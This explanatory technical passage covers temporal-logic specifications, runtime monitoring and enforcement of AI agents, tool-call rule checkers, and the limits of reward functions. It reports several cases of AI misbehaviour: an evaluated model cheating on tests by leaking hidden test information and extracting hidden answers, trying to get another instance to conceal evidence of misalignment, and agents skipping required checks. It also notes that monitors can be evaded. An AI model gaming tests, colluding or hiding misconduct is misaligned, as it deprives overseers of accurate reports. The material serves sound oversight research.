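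When an LTL specification is realisable, the synthesis algorithm can return a program with finitely many internal states. The program therefore doesn't need to store the whole history, and anyone who wants to verify it again has a finite description of it.

### The need for a finite model

An agent that uses a neural network usually comes without such a description. Consider a language model that reads up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once and has a vocabulary of 100,000 different tokens. It has finitely many possible inputs, but there are 10^500,000 of the maximum length alone, too many for any search to check individually. We also cannot tell from the network's weights which inputs we could safely treat as the same. The environment is also a problem, because nobody has a complete list of what users, websites and other programs might do next.

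Random sampling causes a different difficulty, because a language model that gives every token a nonzero probability can produce an unapproved delete command on any request. An accurate model of the assistant therefore contains r→d, and model checking reports a violation of P_safe however rare such commands are. To distinguish a careful assistant from a careless one, we would need the transition probabilities, which are also unknown.

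Developers can still write a finite model M by hand or derive one from logs. For the verification of M to apply to the agent A, M must include everything A can do, so that T(A) ⊆ T(M) ⊆ P. A model derived from logs may not meet this condition, because it leaves out anything the agent has not yet done. If no log contains r→d, the model won't contain it either, and will satisfy P_safe even if the agent can delete files without approval.

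One way to meet the condition is to use a model in which the network can do anything. P_safe still holds in this model if a small program between the network and the disk runs the three-mode automaton for P_safe and carries out delete commands only in the mode *valid*, because the program then blocks every unapproved deletion. This assumes that the network cannot reach the disk by another route or forge the user's approval. The same model violates P_live, because the network can leave a request open forever.

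## Checking a finite record of what an agent did

Anyone who watches an agent sees only a finite prefix of its trace. For example, an observer who has seen only r a cannot yet tell whether the file assistant will satisfy P. *Runtime verification* is the study of what an observer can conclude from such a record while the system is still running.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, introduced three possible verdicts on a finite sequence α:

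- *satisfied*: αβ ∈ P for every trace β;
- *violated*: αβ ∉ P for every trace β;
- *undecided*: αβ ∈ P for some traces β but not for others.

In the first case α is a *good prefix*, and in the second it is a *bad prefix*. Both verdicts are final, because a good prefix stays good and a bad one stays bad however the trace continues (*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2019). A *monitor*, which reads the trace and reports a verdict after each state, can therefore stop once it reports a good or bad prefix.

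| Record so far | P_safe | P_live | P | "A deletion happens at some point" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r a | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| r a d w | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
| r d | violated | undecided | violated | satisfied |

No finite record is enough for a final verdict on P_live, because any record can continue with w w w…, which satisfies P_live, or with r r r…, which violates it. The verdict on P can be "violated" but never "satisfied", because the next two states could always be r d.

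We can build a monitor for P from its five-mode automaton by checking which continuations the automaton accepts and rejects from each mode. From modes 1 to 4, it accepts w w w… and rejects r r r…, so the verdict is "undecided". From mode 5, it rejects everything, so the verdict is "violated". Modes 1 and 2 differ only in whether a request is open, as do modes 3 and 4. This doesn't affect the verdict, so we can merge each pair to get the three-mode automaton for P_safe. A monitor for P therefore detects only violations of P_safe. For LTL formulas in general, Bauer and colleagues give a procedure for building the smallest deterministic monitor that reports every final verdict as early as possible.

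### Monitorability

A specification is *monitorable* if every finite sequence has a finite extension that is a good or bad prefix. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls a finite sequence with no such extension an *ugly prefix*. Every finite sequence is an ugly prefix for P_live, so P_live is not monitorable. P_safe and P are both monitorable, because appending r d to any finite sequence produces a bad prefix.

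Every safety property is monitorable. Any trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix. So if a sequence α has no bad extension, no trace that begins with α can violate the property, which means α is good. The same argument with "good" and "bad" exchanged shows that open properties, such as "a deletion happens at some point", are monitorable. P is also monitorable, though it is neither a safety property nor an open one.

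An undecided record is not always ugly. The formula ¬d U a requires an approval at some point and no deletion before it. The record w w is undecided, but it becomes good if the next state is a and bad if the next state is d. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* uses a formula of this form to show that good, bad and ugly prefixes do not cover all cases.

Monitorability guarantees only that a final verdict remains possible. If the assistant never deletes a file without approval, the verdict on P stays undecided forever. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) surveys several competing definitions of monitorability and describes a version with four verdicts, which splits "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". This makes monitoring P_live more informative, because the user can see whether a request is open. After r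 a, a request is open, so P_live is presumably false, and after r a d w it is presumably true. Either verdict can change at the next step.

### When the run is over

In finite-trace LTL, the record r a violates the formula for P_live if the session has finished, but is undecided while the assistant is still working. The states alone do not show whether the session has finished, since an assistant that has crashed and one waiting for a slow disk can both leave the record r a. A log therefore needs an explicit end marker, or a convention such as treating an hour without activity as the end.

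*LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) applies finite-trace logic to runs still in progress. It calls a record *possibly good* if some extension satisfies the formula, *necessarily good* if every extension does, and *necessarily bad* if none does. For P_live, the record r a is possibly good, but it would fail if the session ended there. Once a session ends, we can confirm P as well as refute it. For example, r a d w satisfies P if the session has finished, but is undecided if the assistant is still running.

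### Intervening in a run

A monitor that sits between an agent and its tools can also prevent violations. According to Basin et al.'s (2012) summary of Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, a mechanism that works by watching a system and halting it when necessary can enforce only safety properties.

A mechanism can halt every run that would violate P, without ever interrupting an acceptable one, only if P is a safety property. Any trace outside P must make the mechanism halt after some finite prefix. That prefix must be bad, meaning that it has no continuation in P, because otherwise the mechanism would also interrupt an acceptable run. Every trace outside P therefore begins with a bad prefix, which is what makes P a safety property. P_live has no bad prefixes, so halting at any point could interrupt an acceptable run, and halting the assistant while a request is open would itself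 cause a violation.

Halting the assistant also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, P₁₀ requires a w within ten states of each request. If nine states have passed without a w, halting the assistant does not produce one. Basin et al. refine Schneider's result by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

An *edit automaton*, a mechanism that can suppress an agent's actions and insert others, can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose an audit log entry must eventually follow every deletion. The mechanism can hold back each delete command until the agent issues the log command, and then carry out both. If the agent never issues the log command, the deletion never happens. If a run already obeyed the rule, its actions still happen in the same order, but later. This works only if the agent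 can continue without seeing the result of the deletion. If it waits for confirmation before issuing the log command, the agent and the mechanism will wait for each other forever.

A mechanism that can insert actions can also enforce P_live for an assistant that runs on a neural network. If the mechanism has a timer and can decline requests itself, it can return the assistant to w after eight steps, even if the network never responds.

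### Rules for language-model agents

Agents built on language models act by calling *tools*, programs that search, read files, send messages and so on. A log of these calls is a finite trace, and several systems from 2026 check such logs against explicit rules.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) extends finite-trace LTL with variables, so that one rule can require the agent to close every file it opens. The rules in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) come from the documentation of *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming language for agents in which programmers can state rules alongside the code. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model both to extract rules from an agent's instructions and to judge whether the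 agent followed them.

| System | What a trace records | Who or what writes the rules | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | Name, arguments, result and position of each tool call | Experts, or in the tests a program that starts from a correct run | Direct evaluation of the formula |
| VIGIL | Action, named arguments, success or failure, and limited output of each call | A language model, from a skill's documentation | A solver for logical constraints |
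| ETAS | Requests for external operations, in order | The programmer | The compiler, or a monitor during the run |
| AgentPex | The agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and all messages | A language model, from the instructions and the task | A language model |

VIGIL's policy language has ready-made forms for common rules, and three of them cover the file assistant's rules. P_safe combines prec(d, a), which allows a deletion only after some approval, with until(r, a, d), which forbids deletions between a request and the next approval. P_live is resp(r, w), which requires a later w for every r. Rules can also contain variables, so we can require the approval and the deletion to be for the same file. The four-state model cannot express this, because its states do not record which file the user approved.

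AgentLTL and VIGIL can check a tool call before it runs. They add the proposed call to the record so far and can block it if the extended record would definitely violate a rule. Neither can decide an "eventually" rule this way, so they check such rules when the run ends.

In ETAS, the compiler works out the possible orders in which a program could request external operations. It accepts the program if all of them satisfy a rule and rejects it if all of them violate the rule. If only some satisfy it, the compiler keeps a finite-state monitor that blocks the first violating request at run time. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the program must request approval before it requests a change to a code repository. The rule does not cover the user's answer, so a program that asks, receives a "no" and requests the change anyway would satisfy it. The example program checks the answer separately.

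### Exact checks

AgentLTL, VIGIL and an ETAS monitor always reach the same verdict when given the same log and formal rules. The tests therefore measure other things, such as how often agents break rules, whether interventions help and whether the rules capture what their authors meant.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on twelve kinds of task, including loops, branches and operations on every item of a list. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

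- Nothing intervened.
- A monitor blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it.
- A monitor blocked violating calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

Elkoussy and Perez scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied, from 0 to 1. Blocking with a warning raised the average score of five models and lowered that of two. The largest gain was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. The setting that could end runs gave three models their lowest average score and one model its highest. Ending a run prevents further violations but also prevents the agent from recovering. They warn that, outside a test, stopping halfway through a transaction can itself cause harm. Their tools performed only simple arithmetic, so these effects may differ in size with real software.

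A model could follow the rules more closely than another and still give fewer correct answers. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs, with an average rule score of 0.74. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher rule score, 0.87, but was correct in only 43% of runs.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, which they had labelled themselves as 72 with violations and 80 without. VIGIL found 69 of the 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms. This is a recall of 95.8% (the share of violations it found) and a precision of 89.6% (the share of its alarms that were correct). They compared it with three alternatives:

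- AgentSpec, which decides on one pending action at a time, found 34 violations, with 12 false alarms.
- Progent, which checks each call against a list of permissions, found 40, with 47 false alarms.
- A language model that read the whole trace found 48, with 5 false alarms.

Much of VIGIL's advantage came from detecting violations that involved several steps. On a second benchmark, where most violations were visible in a single call, VIGIL and the language model performed almost equally well.

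VIGIL's verdicts follow exactly from its rules, but the language model that drafts those rules can get them wrong. One skill had a rule about *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the drafted version omitted the word "bulk". The solver applied the drafted rule correctly, so VIGIL raised a false alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

Li and colleagues also examined 216 runs with published skills, replacing external commands with stand-ins that only logged the calls. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and they confirmed violations in 34 of the runs. In one, the agent's instructions were to stop if a command-line tool was missing or older than a certain version. The version check did not return an acceptable result, but the agent used the tool anyway. Each later command could look harmless on its own, because the violation was that no successful version check came before it.

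The evidence for ETAS is more limited. Tan and colleagues ran part of a coding agent through ten scenarios with prepared model replies, and all ten produced the expected sequence of requests. They also gave the compiler six small test programs. It accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate errors, such as a missing approval. These results suggest that the compiler works as designed, but they do not measure how often agents in ordinary use would break such rules.

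### Judgements by a language model

Some rules are hard to check exactly. For example, deciding whether a customer-service agent gave a subjective opinion requires understanding what it wrote. AgentPex uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to make such judgements.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline, retail and telecom customers. The benchmark gives a run full marks if the database ends in the right state and the agent tells the customer the right things. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of 58 full-mark runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

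Not all of these violations were serious. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which AgentPex found in 128 of the 140 Claude traces. A program could check that rule exactly without a language model. Other violations were more serious, such as the seven instances in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check before changing an account.

Evidence on how reliable the judgements are is limited. Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 reported violations, and none was a false alarm. They checked only two evaluations that reported no violation, which is too few to estimate how many violations AgentPex misses. They also ran the judging model only once per trace, so we do not know how much its scores vary between runs.

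Low scores for following output rules only weakly predicted failure on the benchmark. The ROC-AUC was 0.680, where 0.5 is chance. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores worse than a randomly chosen successful one. The weak relation is not surprising, since the benchmark measures results and the scores concern procedure.

An exact check and a model's judgement can give different results even when they seem to address the same question. Elkoussy and Perez tested whether agents based their answers about computer code on what their tools had returned. The exact check required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. It passed 20.9% of answers, whereas a language model that judged whether the trace supported every claim passed 6.4%. The right names can appear in tool output that doesn't support the answer's claims. The exact check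 also passed refusals that contained no names, just as w w w… satisfies P.

### Two ways to pass a test

Judging whole traces rather than results can greatly change a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its *time horizon*. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

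The model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
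|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

All three estimates come from the same collection of runs. Counting cheating as failure means applying a specification to the whole trace, because a model can break the rules and still give a correct final answer. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which made that estimate very uncertain.

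METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on detecting every case of cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Based on other evidence, METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

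### What a log can leave out or get wrong

A check can only detect violations that are visible in the log it reads. VIGIL missed one violation in which a script created an archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rules required an integrity check between the two steps. Both steps happened inside the script, so the log contained a single call to it and no separate deletion.

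Missing log entries can hide a violation or make acceptable behaviour look like one. Suppose the file assistant's trace begins a r d, which violates P_safe because the new request cancels the approval. If the log omits the r, it contains only a d and passes. If the trace instead begins r a d but the user approved by phone, the log may omit the a and contain only r d, which looks like a violation. VIGIL treats anything absent from the log as not having happened, so it relies on a complete log of tool calls.

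The log may also lack a category for the relevant event. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a reply. If the log records only reading and sending emails, the trace looks harmless. They suggest forbidding everything that the rules do not explicitly allow, but this also requires a system that can detect the extra action.

Even a log that records every event can leave the order of events ambiguous. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent must not acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. A main agent acquires the resource and delegates work on it to a second agent. Depending on how the logging system treats the handover, it may record the main agent's release before or after the second agent does its work. One log satisfies the rule and the other violates it, although both describe the same run.

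A tool's reply also doesn't prove what happened. Sharma and colleagues note that tool calls can fail silently or return outdated results, and that the conversation often doesn't show errors in a database's final state. If the file assistant's log records d whenever the delete tool reports success, it may contain deletions that never happened. ETAS logs an operation's request and completion separately. In a trial run that changes no files, a request to write still appears in the log, so the rule about prior approval still applies. Like VIGIL, ETAS depends on all external operations passing through the system that records them.

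Some violations appear only when we compare several runs, so we cannot find them in even a perfect log of one run. Others may stay hidden because the agent conceals them. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI reported during the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included the model trying to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. METR could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

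## What reward functions can say about traces

A specification divides traces into two classes and treats all members of a class alike. A reward function ranks traces. The *return* of a trace σ is its total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G(σ) = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The reward for step t, Rₜ, is a *Markov reward* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

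We can also turn a specification P into a score by giving 1 to every trace in P and 0 to every other trace. A policy's average score is then J(π), its probability of producing an acceptable trace. For almost every specification, this score is not a return. If it were, any algorithm that maximises the average return could maximise J directly.

### Yes-or-no scores

Suppose σ and τ agree for their first n steps, and no reward is larger than Rmax in size. The first n terms of their returns cancel, and each later pair of rewards differs by at most 2Rmax, so

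|G(σ) − G(τ)| ≤ 2Rmax(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = 2Rmax·γⁿ/(1 − γ).

If two traces share their first n states and every state's reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, their discounted returns differ by at most 2Rmaxγⁿ/(1 − γ). For Rmax = 1, γ = 0.99 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.009. The bound approaches zero as n grows, so traces with a long common prefix have nearly equal returns, which means the return is continuous in the prefix topology.

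The score for P_safe is not continuous. The trace w w w… scores 1, but a trace that starts with 1,001 w's followed by a d scores 0, although the two agree for 1,000 steps. Larger rewards only postpone the problem. Raising Rmax to 1,000,000 delays the bound's fall to 0.009 by about 1,375 steps. A yes-or-no score can be continuous only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine it, so P has to be one of the sets decided in finite time. The argument does not require the Markov condition, so it also applies to bounded rewards that depend on the whole history.

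Markov rewards exclude even more. Leaving actions aside, let ρ be a trace that starts with s₁, and put a state s₀ in front of it. Then

G(s₀ρ) = R(s₀, s₁) + γG(ρ).

If two traces start with the same state and have returns 1 and 0, putting s₀ in front of both gives returns that differ by γ, but two yes-or-no scores can differ only by 0 or 1. So a yes-or-no score is a Markov return only if the first state alone decides it. Even "the second state is w" is not a Markov return, although the first two states are enough to decide it.

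The return can still contain all the information about a trace. Give the states w, r, a and d the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let γ = 1/10. The return of r a d w w w… is then 1.23, and that of r d w w w… is 1.3. The digits give the trace, so some function f turns the return into the score for P. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) uses the same idea to show that a function of the return can reproduce any function from traces to numbers. However, f may have to give very different scores to nearly equal returns. For P_safe, it must map 0 to 1 but map 0.0003, 0.00003 and so on to 0.

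### Equal values and equal optimal policies

Rewards and specifications can still favour the same behaviour. For example, the rule "never delete anything" can be paired with a reward of −1 for each deletion. With γ = 0.99, returns range from about −100 to 0, so they are not yes-or-no scores, but only traces without a deletion have return 0. If the assistant can avoid all deletions, the policies with the highest average return are those that delete with probability 0, and these also have the highest J.

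We could also accept every trace whose return is at least a threshold c. Since returns are continuous, the accepted set is closed and is therefore a safety property, so no threshold defines P_live. Conversely, if the reward can depend on history, we can define any safety property this way by setting c = 0 and giving a reward of −1 when the trace first completes a bad prefix and 0 at every other step.

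### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks a Markov reward can express in a given finite environment. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must communicate it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice's task takes one of three forms:

- a *set of acceptable policies*;
- a *policy ordering*, which ranks some or all policies;
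- a *trajectory ordering*, which ranks sequences of N state–action pairs, for example by putting a safe arrival within thirty steps first.

All policies here are deterministic and choose an action from the current state alone. The value of a policy is its expected return from the start state. A reward function expresses an ordering of policies if their values have the same order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do. Under the main criterion, it expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. A weaker criterion lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

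Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three forms, some environment and task have no suitable Markov reward function. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state, as in "exclusive or".

Suppose an assistant backs up photos and then documents, and can put each on disk 1 or disk 2. The user wants photos and documents on different disks, but doesn't mind which goes where. Policy 12 puts photos on disk 1 and documents on disk 2, and the other policies are named in the same way. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21.

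The choice of disk does not affect what the assistant backs up next, so every policy has the same discounted number of visits to each state. Call these numbers p for photos and q for documents. The value of policy ij is

V(ij) = p·R(photos, i) + q·R(documents, j).

Adding the values in pairs gives

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22),

because both sides contain the same four terms. If 12 and 21 were both better than 11 and 22, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the task, even under the weaker criterion. With p = 1 and q = γ, the same equation rules out the corresponding ordering of two-step trajectories.

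The two criteria differ, for example, when only policy 22 is unacceptable. If the other three policies have equal values, the equation gives 22 the same value, so the main criterion fails. A reward of 1 for using disk 1 and 0 for using disk 2 meets the weaker criterion, because 22 earns nothing and every other policy earns a positive reward.

### Policies and traces

The user's rule about disks is easy to state as a set of traces if each state records the disk in use:

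G(disk1 → X disk2) ∧ G(disk2 → X disk1).

But some sets of acceptable policies do not correspond to any set of traces. Suppose each installation of the assistant handles only photos or only documents, with equal probability. Policy 11 can then produce two traces, one in which it puts photos on disk 1 forever and one in which it puts documents there forever. Policy 12 can also produce the photo trace, and policy 21 can also produce the document trace. Under the inclusion definition, any specification that accepts 12 and 21 must contain both traces, so it also accepts 11.

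Abel and colleagues give another example in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward function can make one policy better than the other from the start state. This limit is not specific to rewards, because the two policies produce the same traces and so no set of traces can separate them either.

### Adding memory to the state

A robot in a grid might have to "always move in the same direction". If its state is its position, the task has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. Abel and colleagues state that no Markov reward makes these four better than all others. The reason is easiest to see if the robot can start in any cell. If all four policies are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so a robot that turns at every step is optimal too.

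A more general obstacle also applies to the weaker criterion. If a policy is not optimal, we can change its action in some single state without lowering its value, and repeating this leads to an optimal policy. If every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, these changes can never make an acceptable policy unacceptable. Abel and colleagues conclude that single-state changes must connect any two acceptable policies without leaving the acceptable set. Policies 12 and 21 differ in two states, and the four direction policies differ in every cell, so neither set meets this condition.

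This condition alone excludes many sets. An environment with four states and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 policies and 3,240 pairs of policies. Only 324 of those pairs differ in exactly one state, so at most a tenth of all two-policy sets are expressible.

The direction task becomes expressible if we add the robot's last direction to its state. A grid with 100 cells then has 500 states, because each cell comes with one of four last directions or "none yet". The first move earns 0, as does every move that repeats the last direction, while every turn earns −1. A trace has return 0 exactly when the robot never turns, so the best policies are those that keep going straight. (Policies that differ only in states they never reach still have equal values, so we have to count all of them as acceptable.)

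This reward also illustrates the continuity bound. With γ = 0.99, a single turn at step 1,000 lowers the return by about 0.00004. The reward has the right optimal policies, but it gives a learning algorithm only a weak signal to avoid late turns.

Abel and colleagues recognise that rewards could depend on history, but treat the state set as part of a given environment. They point out that a general history-based reward is hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows quickly with length. *Reward machines* instead use a finite automaton to store only what the task needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the automaton as supplying enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markovian again. According to *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), this usually limits reward machines to properties that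 regular languages can describe. That excludes tasks that need unlimited counting, such as checking that deletions never outnumber approvals.

### Finding a reward function or proving that none exists

For a task in any of the three forms, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. For each state s and action u, let

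ρ(s, u) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, uₜ = u)

be the policy's discounted expected number of uses of u in s. For a reward that depends on the state and action, the policy's value is the sum of R(s, u)·ρ(s, u) over all pairs. If we treat the rewards as unknowns, a comparison between two policies becomes a linear inequality. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List the *fringe*, which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
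2. Compute ρ for the acceptable policies and the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to be worse by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, return the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward function expresses the set.

The fringe can be much smaller than the full set of unacceptable policies. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 policies, but a single acceptable policy has a fringe of only 20. Checking the fringe is enough because any other unacceptable policy can be improved step by step until it is optimal. These steps must pass through the fringe to enter the acceptable set, so the original policy is no better than some fringe policy.

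The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description if rewards can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with a finite set of possible rewards is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case quickly.

The algorithm can also look for one reward function that works in several environments. This may fail even if the task is expressible in each environment separately. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent must choose action 1 in one state and action 2 in another. The actions have opposite effects in the two environments, so the agent ends up staying in a different state in each. A reward that depends only on the state would have to make each state better than the other, which is impossible. Rewarding the right actions would solve the problem in this example. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar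 cases exist for rewards on actions, but do not prove it.

### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To estimate how often a reward function exists, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each, using 200 sets for every data point. They varied the numbers of states and actions, γ, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from each other. By default, the environment had four states and three actions, with γ = 0.95.

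In nearly all settings, some sets could not be expressed. More sets met the weaker criterion than the main one. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies differed more, which fits the requirement that single-state changes connect them. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. Random sets of policies may also be unlike the tasks people care about, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often a designer will meet the problem.

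Another experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward function that the algorithm had produced. The agent moved through a small grid with a goal and a fire, and sometimes slipped sideways. Under the two acceptable policies, which were very cautious, an agent next to the fire moved at right angles to the obvious route and relied on slips to make progress. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close but did not match one exactly, because that reward makes slightly different policies optimal.

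### Two rankings that separate logic from reward

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, including Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL. They call one at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. For each pair, they determined whether this holds in each direction. They rank policies under an LTL formula by the probability that the trace satisfies it.

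Suppose an assistant can either wait in its starting state or wipe the disk, after which nothing else can happen. Let α be its probability of wiping the disk at each step. For the formula "the assistant never wipes the disk", J is 1 if α = 0. For any larger α, the assistant eventually wipes the disk with probability 1, so J is 0.

No Markov reward gives this ranking. As α approaches 0, wiping the disk within any fixed number of steps becomes very unlikely, and discounting makes later steps almost irrelevant, so the value changes continuously with α. If all policies with α > 0 have the same value, the policy with α = 0 must have that value too. For comparison, the last column below uses a reward of 1 for each step that starts with the disk intact, with γ = 0.99.

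| α | Probability of never wiping the disk | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 99.99 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 90.99 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.98 |

The LTL ranking places α = 0.000001 and α = 0.5 at the same level, so it is not obviously better than the reward's ranking. But the reward is nearly the same for an assistant that is certain to wipe the disk eventually and one that never will.

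Subramani and colleagues also show that rewards can express a preference that LTL can't. Their example is an environment with one state and three actions, all of which lead back to that state. A designer wants the policy that always takes action A to rank above the one that always takes B, and the B policy to rank above the one that always takes C. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 produce this order, with returns of 100, 0 and −100 for γ = 0.99. No LTL formula can, because each policy produces only one trace, and a formula is either true or false on it. The same holds for any other set of traces, since a single set gives only two levels, but a designer could use two specifications in order of priority.

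Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise. Their results cover policies that depend only on the current state, and they did not study in detail how hard each kind of objective is to optimise.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that every continuous objective is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct"). This means that some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that we can bound without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. The result holds because the learner can ignore everything after some finite number of steps. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, everything after step 986 changes the return by at most 0.01.

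Yang and colleagues also cite their earlier proof that LTL objectives in general are not PAC-learnable. The table suggests why. An agent cannot rule out a tiny α however many steps it observes without losing the disk, yet J depends entirely on whether α is exactly 0. Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary, since they also describe a learnable objective that is not continuous.

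### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that rewards can capture any goal. Richard Sutton stated this in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Abel and colleagues' examples contradict a strict version with fixed states and a Markov reward. Whether they also contradict Sutton's looser wording depends on what inputs we allow the signal to have.

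In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney consider an agent that sees only a stream of observations and can base its actions on the whole history. As Abel and Ho (2026) summarise the paper's theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent a preference between policies exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. The theorem also assumes that preferring one policy to another means preferring its outcomes at every sufficiently long time horizon, and that the values rank outcomes in the same order as these preferences.

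Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice between lotteries:

- We can compare any two lotteries.
- If we prefer A to B and B to C, we prefer A to C.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which we prefer.
- If B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires preferences to treat delay as a discounted sum does. In such a sum, putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between their values by that step's discount factor.

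A preference for a higher probability of P_live satisfies the first four axioms, since a probability is the expected value of a yes-or-no score. It fails the fifth, as the traces a a a… and a w w w… show. Both satisfy P_live because neither contains a request, but if we put r in front of each, only the second still satisfies it. The difference between their scores has gone from 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by a discount factor can't give 1. Recording in the state whether a request is open removes this conflict. But a discount factor below 1 would also require a delay to shrink the difference between satisfying P_live and violating it, and a delay doesn't change that difference.

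Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives that violate such axioms are reasonable goals or signs of confused preferences. P_live seems to be a reasonable goal, and it violates the assumption about time rather than the theory of choice between lotteries.

Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), identify three kinds of task that Markov rewards cannot always express: multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. Multi-objective tasks balance several aims. For example, suppose an assistant with a single state can serve user X or user Y at each step, and we want it to serve both. Under any Markov reward, the value of choosing by coin toss is the average of the values of always serving X and always serving Y, so it cannot be higher than both. The LTL formula G F X ∧ G F Y, which requires the assistant to serve each user infinitely often, ranks the coin toss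 first because that policy satisfies it with probability 1 and the other two satisfy it with probability 0.

Risk-sensitive tasks depend on more than the average outcome. If the reward is −1 for each lost file and we ignore discounting, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 files has the same expected reward as certainly losing ten. A user may find the first much worse. The safety property "at most ten lost files" distinguishes them, since the first policy violates it with probability 0.01 and the second never does. Modal tasks concern what the agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to waiting. No set of traces can express these tasks either.

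Subramani and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Miura that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be expressed even with several rewards at once. They also describe a dispute over whether a single reward is enough in principle. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising one reward is enough to drive most intelligent behaviour, while Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that building and aligning general AI requires several. Abel and Ho cite work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) that adds a running total to the agent's state, which makes it possible to express goals such as keeping a return within a certain range.

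### Degrees of failure

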